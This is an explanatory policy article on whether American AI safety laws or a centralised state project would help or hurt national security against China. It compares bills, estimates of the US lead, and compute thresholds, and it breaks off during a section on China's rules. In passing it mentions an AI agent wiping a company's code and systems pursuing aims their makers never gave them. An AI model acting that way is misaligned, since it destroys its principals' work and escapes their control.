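# Whether centralising or regulating AI development raises or lowers national security risk

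## What is meant by centralising, regulating and national security risk

Governments and their advisers disagree about whether binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) companies, or a single state-led AI project, would make a country safer. Opponents of domestic rules argue that AI may determine the military and economic balance between states, and that foreign programmes will continue regardless of those rules, so delays from compliance would help rivals. Their critics answer that AI strengthens a country only to the extent that its systems are secure and reliable, and that rules can help make them so. They also argue that concentrating a country's AI in a few hands gives thieves, saboteurs and would-be autocrats a single target.

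Fear of a foreign rival leads some people to oppose almost any rule on AI development. It leads others to favour the heaviest intervention, a state project that pools every company's staff and chips. Many people who want safety rules would dread such a project.

### Basic terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from instructions written line by line. Training produces a file of learned numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Most of the leading American companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Such models are called closed or proprietary. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Training and running a model both take computing power, or compute, often counted in operations.

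A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose that status without becoming less capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a fixed level of ability, at which AI can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant mental work a person can do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a similar distinction in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) and points out that a powerful model matters for national security whether or not it is at the frontier.

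A country's lead is how many months or years its best models are ahead of another country's. First-mover advantage is the lasting benefit a state would gain from reaching AGI before its rivals. The size of one does not determine the size of the other. For example, a state that reaches AGI three months before a rival gains little lasting benefit if the rival then has all the same capabilities.

Regulating means setting binding rules on how companies build, test, release or sell AI. Centralising means reducing the number of independent organisations that build or hold frontier models, in the extreme case to a single state-run project.

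### From incident reports to a state project

The lightest form of state action is incident reporting, which requires a company to tell the government when its system has caused or nearly caused harm, but does not restrict what the company builds or sells. CNAS recommends compulsory disclosure of certain severe risks, especially from models that companies use only internally, because the public would be unlikely to notice problems with them.

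In pre-release testing, officials or outside experts examine a model before its developer releases it. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, between its launch and the planned publication of its weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI and CAISI could publish that result, but neither had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights. A domestic testing rule can go further if the law lets officials delay or block a release after a bad result.

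Under licensing, a company may not train or release a model above some threshold until the state grants it a permit, which the state can refuse or withdraw. An export control is a legal limit on selling or giving a technology to foreigners, whether chips, model weights or access to a model. Its place on the scale depends on the company, because it barely affects one that sells only at home but can ruin one that depends on foreign customers.

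Under public ownership, the state buys a developer or takes a share in it. China already has partial forms of this. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party say that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders support leading Chinese developers that run at a heavy loss.

The strongest measure is a single state project. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. As CNAS recounts, European academics developed the first ideas for nuclear energy, and the American government then launched the project to turn them into weapons. About a decade later, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private nuclear power plants. In AI, by contrast, private companies lead while the technology is still young. A government that wanted a single project now would have to absorb those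 companies or displace them.

In the United States, regulation also depends on which government makes the rules. Pre-emption is when a federal law or order overrides state laws. It can replace as many as fifty sets of state rules with one national set, or remove them without replacing them.

Regulation can centralise AI development, but it does not have to. Suppose ten companies build frontier models, and a new law gives a public institute two weeks to test each model before release. Testing might cost a few million dollars per model, and all ten companies would stay in business. If a licence instead required data centres hardened against foreign intelligence services, at a cost of several billion dollars, perhaps only two of the ten could afford it. That rule would centralise the industry even if its drafters did not intend this.

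An industry can also centralise without regulation. CNAS finds meaningful concentration already among the companies that supply chips and data centres and among those that build models. It thinks mergers along the supply chain and circular financing deals may increase that concentration. Antitrust law is a form of regulation that works against centralisation.

### Six channels of risk

"National security risk" is too broad a term to say that a policy raises or lowers it without specifying which risk. Most of the arguments concern six risks: falling behind a rival, theft of models, loss or outage of a capability the state relies on, abuse of concentrated power at home, accidents and misuse, and provoking a rival into speeding up or attacking.

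A country can lead in one part of the AI contest and fall behind in another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, discusses a division of the contest into five races: to develop AGI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to turn it into military and intelligence power, and to avoid a large disaster caused by AI. American companies have the best models, yet the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner found American businesses turning to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, likewise warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

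Jackson makes the strongest case that managing risk makes a country stronger. Jackson argues that what matters in the long run is net benefit, meaning everything a country gains from AI over the years minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Competition continues after the first state reaches AGI, and a state that gets there second can overtake it if it suffers fewer damaging failures. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that benefits build up gradually. If the first state could immediately use AGI to shut the others out, there would be no long competition, and the opponents of domestic rules would have the stronger argument. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and cannot settle which of these would happen.

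Theft is a special worry with AI because the whole product is a file. A thief who copies the weights gets the capability without paying for the training, and the victim loses much of its lead. A model's abilities can also be copied, more slowly, without a break-in. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models in bulk and reproduce their abilities. Centralising helps guard against theft because one site is easier to protect than ten, but that site may become a single point of failure, a component whose theft, loss or misuse brings down everything that depends on it.

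Loss or outage is a risk even if nobody steals a model. A ministry that relies on one company's model can lose access to it if the data centre burns down, the company fails or the supplier cuts off service. If the supplier is foreign, its government may also restrict access. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Open weights give some protection, since no provider can change or withdraw a copy that the user already holds. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) notes this benefit alongside the dangers of open weights.

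Abuse of concentrated power is a risk from inside the country. A government with sole control of a very capable system could use it to watch its opponents, or to replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. A company in that position could dictate terms to the government. CNAS warns that if one AI provider becomes too big to fail, the state may lose some of its power to protect national security. It also warns that a scattered market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to get developers to agree on safety practices.

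Accidents are failures that nobody intended, such as an AI agent wiping a company's code or a system pursuing aims its makers never gave it. Jackson borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident", which is that some failures will happen in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another, however good the safety devices are. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. According to public reports cited by the House committees, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A state can try to lower the risk of misuse through non-proliferation, which limits who obtains a dangerous capability, or through resilience, which helps society withstand the harm no matter who has the capability.

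The last channel, provocation, works against the first. The steps that would widen a lead most are often the ones a rival has most reason to fear. A state that thinks its rival is close to a permanent advantage may rush its own programme or attack the rival's, by sabotage or by force. CNAS describes how developers in such a rush put aside the problems of misuse and control to stay ahead. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats enough stability among competing actors as a precondition for humanity to benefit from AI at all.

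A ban on publishing the weights of American frontier models would lower one national security risk and raise another. Once weights are public, AISI explains, the developer can no longer monitor users, cut off their access or recall the model, and others can remove its safeguards. A ban would lower the risk of American models being misused in this way. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and American businesses that wanted a leading model to download and adapt would have to use a Chinese one. CNAS warns against ceding that market, so the ban would raise the risk of falling behind. While the best open-weight model is Chinese, as it was in December 2026, the reduction in misuse looks small, because an attacker can download that model instead.

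### Who builds frontier AI, and how large the American lead is

As of December 2026, a few American companies lead AI development, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By the measure of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive providers of closed models, compared with far more providers of open ones. The strongest challengers are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Not every American company is ahead of all of them. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index when it launched in October 2026.

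The best recent estimate of closed models' lead over open-weight models is about three months. It comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

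This method compares publication dates. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The method would also leave out a Chinese company's best model if the company kept it closed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before it published the weights, so counting from the launch would cut the 64 days to 52.

Other measurements show a longer lead. CAISI (2026) estimated that in spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It used a method from school examinations, treating models as pupils and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI found the abilities that best fitted the results, giving equal weight to five fields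 from mathematics to hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on difficult science questions, against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, knowingly or not, which is a reason to suspect that three months is too low. But Raschka and CAISI also measured different models, more than half a year apart, and this explains part of the difference between their figures.

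Over a longer period, Epoch AI found Chinese models seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch AI (2026) found that open-weight models from any country were four months behind on average in the first part of 2026. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 declared the gap between the two countries effectively closed, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. But the argument about rules depends on how long the trailing side will need to catch up, which a difference in scores does not measure.

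The lead also varies by skill. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Moonshot's model comparable to an Anthropic model from June and judged that the gap had broadly held. The House committees say the assumption of a safe six-month lead has failed in cybersecurity. Their main example is an American developer's finding that a Zhipu model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been the state of the art five months before. Five months is within AISI's range, so the committees and the testers disagree less about the size of the gap than about whether it is safe.

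A rule that held back every new American model by two weeks would use up about 15% of a three-month lead, or 6% of an eight-month one. A six-month pause would use up all of the three-month lead and three-quarters of the eight-month one. These figures apply only to publicly released models. A company waiting for a test result can keep using the new model internally and training its successor, so delaying a release may not slow research by the same amount.

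## American AI safety laws and the argument that they help China

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing and said that the way to beat China in AI was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar statements from across Washington. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans living under Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals do not quite match its users' goals.

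The argument that American AI safety laws help China depends on five claims: the laws take up developers' time or money, this shortens America's lead, a shorter lead makes America less secure, China faces no equal burden, and the laws don't improve security enough to make up for the loss.

These steps fit into one inequality. Let d be the delay in months that a rule causes at home, r the delay in months that the rival's own rules cause there, v the security value of each month of lead, and g the security gain from the rule. The rule makes the country less secure if v × (d − r) > g. People who accept the whole argument think d and v are large and r and g are close to zero. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes it on the grounds that leads do not last, good rules cause little delay, and unregulated speed creates dangers of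 its own.

### The 2021 letter against antitrust bills

The argument that regulation helps China is older than the American AI safety laws. In September 2021, twelve former national security officials wrote to the leaders of the House, asking them to hold back a package of antitrust bills that would have restricted the largest technology companies. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) first reported the letter. The signatories included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. They warned that severely restricting only the American giants would clear the way for Chinese dominance. According to The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China*, they wanted "more deliberate analysis" of the effect on competition with China before Congress went ahead.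 TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, later used the letter in *Fact check Sen. Feinstein is right to raise national security concerns* to argue against another antitrust bill.

Two replies anticipated much of the later debate. The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, wrote to the same House leaders that the signatories had "financial and other direct ties to Big Tech companies" and that shielding monopolists as national champions would itself be dangerous. According to News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup*, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution said that China was regulating its own digital platforms. If so, the bills would not have imposed a burden that only American companies faced.

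The signatories' call for more analysis of a harm is not evidence of that harm. Their ties do not make them wrong, but officials with a stake in the companies were poorly placed to supply the missing evidence. None of the AI safety laws that followed would break up a company or limit its market share, so the claim that size itself protects the country has little bearing on them.

### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

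California's SB 1047, the strictest American bill on frontier models, never became law. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to be able to shut a covered model down completely. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the bill went much further than the European Union's AI Act. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome.

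OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. In August 2024 it wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules because frontier AI affects national security and competitiveness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason. He wrote that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

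In a March 2025 submission to the White House, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and claimed that state AI rules could undermine national security. Google asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws on frontier models. House Republicans then put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that year's budget bill, and the head of an industry group called the ban important in the race against China. The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

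States kept legislating, but more cautiously. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December. Both require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover how the company protects its model weights. Neither law includes a shutdown duty. Legislators considered requiring outside audits in both laws but dropped the idea, though Illinois lawmakers kept an audit requirement in SB 315 in 2026.

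In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House told Congress that states should not regulate AI development. It called this development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

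The argument that conflicting state laws help China is about who should regulate AI, and it works only if the conflicts are large enough to slow companies down. State laws on frontier models mostly agree. CSIS found the same core duties in every bill it compared, and New York rewrote its law to use California's threshold. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives it 72 hours, but a company that meets the shorter deadline meets both.

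The first serious federal attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would turn most of the states' duties into federal law, add an audit every six months, and bar states from regulating model development for three years. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also give CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Trahan had already faced considerable criticism over the pre-emption clause, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI, but advised Congress not to pass it as written and asked for narrower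 pre-emption and stronger federal powers.

The same group of sponsors then put the frontier provisions into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers. Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pass a yearly audit. A company with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion of such spending must also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records.

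| Measure | Status | Main duties on the largest developers | Outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Safety plan, full shutdown ability, incident reports in 72 hours | Yes | – |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports in 15 days | Optional | $1 million per violation |
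| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, December 2025 | As SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours | Optional | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | As SB 53; suspends state laws on model development for three years | Every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, July 2026 | As SB 53, plus registration; blocks similar state duties | Yearly, plus continuing verification for the very largest | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

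All the measures that shorten the 15-day or 72-hour reporting deadline for emergencies give developers 24 hours to report an incident that puts lives in immediate danger. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### What compliance costs in money

Neither the sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act nor the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the earlier draft with state law includes an estimate of compliance costs, but the spending thresholds give a sense of proportion. If audits, lawyers and reporting staff cost a developer $10 million a year, compliance would add 3% to the AI development spending of a company that only just qualifies for the middle tier (about $330 million a year) and 0.3% to that of a company that only just qualifies for the top tier.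 Costs of that size are unlikely to decide a contest with China.

Abiri concedes that costs can grow well beyond that. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or credit lines. The AI bills are designed to avoid this by putting the heaviest duties on the richest companies. Cheap paperwork can also become expensive later, for example if federal rules for the contents of safety plans end up requiring specific security hardware.

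Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data saved it 58% of the time it had needed to clear outside data for use. Firms in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", where they try out products under supervision, received authorisation 40% faster than usual. These examples are weaker than they look, because IBM was describing its own governance programme, and the sandbox firms had applied to take part and been accepted by the regulator, so they may already have been better prepared than other firms seeking authorisation.

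Abiri's example from medicine partly supports the argument that safety laws help China. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let the agency charge industry fees and set deadlines for its reviews, which is good evidence that money and deadlines make a regulator faster. But 9.9 months is still longer than the American lead in AI by most current estimates, so even a reformed review of this kind would be too slow for frontier AI.

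### What a review costs in time

None of the laws in force requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so a mandatory review period is still hypothetical. A 30-day review would equal 32% of the 93-day American lead in Raschka's comparison, and a 90-day review would equal 97%. If the lead is eight months, as CAISI estimates, the figures would be 12% and 37%.

Those percentages are the true loss only if delaying a release also delays research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, its rival keeps a steady pace, and each model must pass a 30-day review before release. If the company can train the next model during the review, every release comes 30 days late, but the delay does not grow. If research must stop until the review ends, the company loses another 30 days with every model. By the fourth model it has lost 120 days, more than the whole 93-day lead.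 A 90-day review that blocks research would eliminate the lead by the second model.

| | Lost after the first model | Lost after the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review, research continues | 30 days of release, no research | 30 days of release, no research |
| 30-day review, research stops | 30 days | 120 days |
| 90-day review, research continues | 90 days of release, no research | 90 days of release, no research |
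| 90-day review, research stops | 90 days | 360 days |

Delaying a release may shorten the public lead by less than the length of the delay, because rivals learn from what a company releases. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, the first OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept the method secret, but the release proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train on a released model's answers. Anthropic has documented Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose. A 30-day delay therefore also delays rivals, to the extent that their progress depends on access to the American model.

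Delaying a release still means that American businesses and agencies get the better model later, and that the developer loses sales that would have paid for research. The faster AI improves, the more progress a delay gives up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. At that rate, a 30-day delay gives up as much progress as a 57-day delay would have before.

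OpenAI itself now supports a review of this kind. Its blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before each frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The deadline puts a firm limit on the delay, but it also means that an understaffed CAISI would let models through unexamined, so the security benefit depends on CAISI's budget.

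The FRONTIER Act contains one power that could stop research. The commerce secretary may suspend a model's development and internal use, as well as its release, on finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a fresh finding. Together the two orders could last 135 days, which is longer than the 93-day lead. But an order would bind only one company while the others carried on, so the country's lead would shrink only by the gap between the suspended model and the best one from another American developer. That gap might be a few weeks, or there might be none.

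### The threshold of 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. SB 53, the RAISE Act and both federal bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the year's Claude models do not meet that definition.

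Anthropic is still partly subject to the laws if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would then count as a frontier developer and would need a safety plan and audits. But the Act requires release reports only for models above the threshold, defines catastrophic risk as risk from those models, and lets emergency orders restrict only those models. If a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, the commerce secretary could not use the emergency power against it. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no obligations under the Act, however much it spent.

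Developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models. According to CSIS, in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. All three were well behind the frontier by the end of the year.

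Lowering the threshold would create the opposite problem by covering many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI also concluded that regulators would have to raise thresholds over time or deal with a very large number of models. Raising them makes sense if the best models always use the most compute. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach, letting officials raise the compute threshold by rule but requiring a new law to lower it. If the same abilities keep requiring less compute, the regulator will need to lower the threshold but will only have the power to raise it.

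Newsom had identified the weakness in his veto message two years earlier. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper in favour of such thresholds, also advised regulators to update them and combine them with other measures. The European Union allows its AI Office to designate a model below the threshold as risky, and American legislators could copy that, or use test results instead of compute.

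A threshold that misses the best models weakens the argument that the laws help China, because the laws then slow American companies less than opponents fear. The country also gets less protection from them than their sponsors hope.

### Whether a few months of lead are worth protecting

Abiri argues that leads do not last, citing how quickly Chinese models caught up. On a public ranking in which users choose between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

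Gaps in test scores exaggerate the change, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. The American lead has been much steadier when measured in time, and Epoch AI estimates that it never fell below four months from 2023 to 2025. Chinese developers soon match each American advance, but by then American companies have usually made another. The United States can therefore stay ahead for years, even if it never has any one ability to itself for long.

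The importance of a lead of a few months depends on what a state can do with an ability before anyone else has it. Arbel and Tokson think it could do little, because they see no point at which the race ends and expect AI knowledge to keep leaking. They acknowledge that AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a permanent one, but they doubt this will happen because returns to research usually diminish and because power and chips would limit growth. OpenAI's blueprint, written around the same time, reports early signs of such self-improvement in current systems. The security value of a month's lead is therefore the least certain part of the argument, and RAND's exercises on the value of being first are the main attempt to test it.

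### Whether China escapes the cost

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, that China accepts the benefits of international agreements but uses state power to avoid the obligations. They argue that American companies would mostly obey any limits on AI because American courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They also argue that inspectors could not check compliance, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

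The paper is about treaties, whereas a state or federal law involves no agreement that China could cheat on. For SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, the relevant question is whether Chinese developers face comparable burdens from their own government. To some extent they do. According to Abiri, Baidu held back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators completed a security assessment. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer also includes any entity in interstate or foreign commerce, so its text could cover a Chinese company selling in the United States, though it would be hard to enforce against weights that anyone can download.

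Dodge and Hochberg do support some regulation. They want strict export controls on chips, software, cloud access and the movement of skilled people, all of which would bind American companies. They think the United States should restrict what reaches its rivals but not how fast it builds. This position is coherent, but it assumes that building without restraint creates no serious dangers at home.

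### What the rules gain

Abiri argues that weak oversight of AI creates national security risks. In the near term, it leaves a country exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. Later, frontier models could guide small groups through the design and release of biological weapons. In the long term, a race could push a state into deploying AGI that nobody can control. In each case the danger comes partly from a country's own models, so moving faster than China does not remove it.

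Here Abiri makes a strong case about the dangers but a weaker one for the remedy. An American law does nothing about a comparable Chinese model with public weights. There is also little evidence that safety plans reduce harm, partly because large companies already write them. A law that requires only what a company already does neither burdens the company nor improves safety. Companies have more room to improve what they actually do. The 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven developers reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism. An audit that got the other four to test properly would be an improvement.

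Theft is the clearest case in which a rule could protect the lead itself. Suppose that stealing the best weights would wipe out a 93-day lead, and that a security rule would delay research by three days. On average, the rule would save more time than it lost if it lowered the chance of such a theft by more than 3/93, or about three percentage points. A rule that delayed research by 30 days would have to lower it by about 32 points. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the comparison favours security rules that cause little delay over long reviews. It also favours rules that set a minimum standard of protection, as the FRONTIER Act would. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security and keep to the description, so a developer can comply with a poor plan.

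In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2025) makes a conservative case for rules based on public trust, arguing that China can order its people to use AI while the United States has to persuade Americans to use it. In surveys, 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. In another poll, 81% of respondents said that laws on responsible use would make them more willing to trust AI. Dorsey therefore wants Congress to pass federal standards before it overrides state laws.

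People's answers to polls about trust may not predict which AI they use. American companies have turned to cheap Chinese models, which suggests that price matters more than trust, at least for businesses. Dorsey's point is more convincing about the public. Much of it concerns chatbots that harm children, and a scandal of that kind could turn voters against AI in general. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act deal with catastrophes and would do little to prevent such a scandal.

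Jackson's argument that managing risk is a competitive strength rests on an example in which the country that gets advanced AI second suffers 5% less from accidents and misuse. The more harm AI does, the sooner the second country overtakes the first. If AI brings the first country a benefit B and a harm H each month, and the second country starts T months later with the same benefit and a harm of 0.95H, the second country catches up in total net benefit T × (B − 0.95H) / (0.05H) months after the first country starts.

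If the first country has a three-month lead and costs are 90% of benefits, the second country catches up in about ten months. This takes just over five years if costs are half of benefits, and about 45 years if they are a tenth. A small advantage in managing risk is therefore decisive only if AI does almost as much harm as good. If AI did less harm relative to its benefits, the second country would need a far larger advantage in safety, or the first would have to suffer a disaster.

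Jackson also argues that most of the useful work lies outside the laboratories that SB 53 and the federal bills cover. In Jackson's view, lasting advantage depends more on how businesses, local governments and infrastructure operators deploy models and recover when the models fail than on how companies develop them. Some of that work may need regulation, but little of it would delay a frontier model.

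## China's regulation of its own AI companies

China is the best available test of the claim that regulation makes a country fall behind in AI. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan (2026) argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on what the rules require and which parts of AI development they affect.

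### From recommendation algorithms to content labels

The Chinese government began regulating AI companies in 2021 with rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news or products a person sees. Companies had to register influential algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2022 the government added rules on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video.

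According to Sheehan, the 2023 regulation on generative AI had by far the greatest effect. Officials wrote it after the launch of ChatGPT, mainly to stop public chatbots from producing content that breaks China's censorship rules. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in each file's metadata.

Each regulation covers a narrow subject and reuses tools from earlier ones, such as the register of algorithms. China still had no general AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *China Will Speed Up Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

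### What a company must do before a public launch

A company must file a generative AI service with the regulator before launch if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers any general chatbot. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration with local officials.

The test methods are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It grew out of a technical document from early 2024 and took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process.

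| Stage | Minimum work | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data sources | Sample every source before and after collecting from it | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtering training data | For each type of data, check 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the total by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
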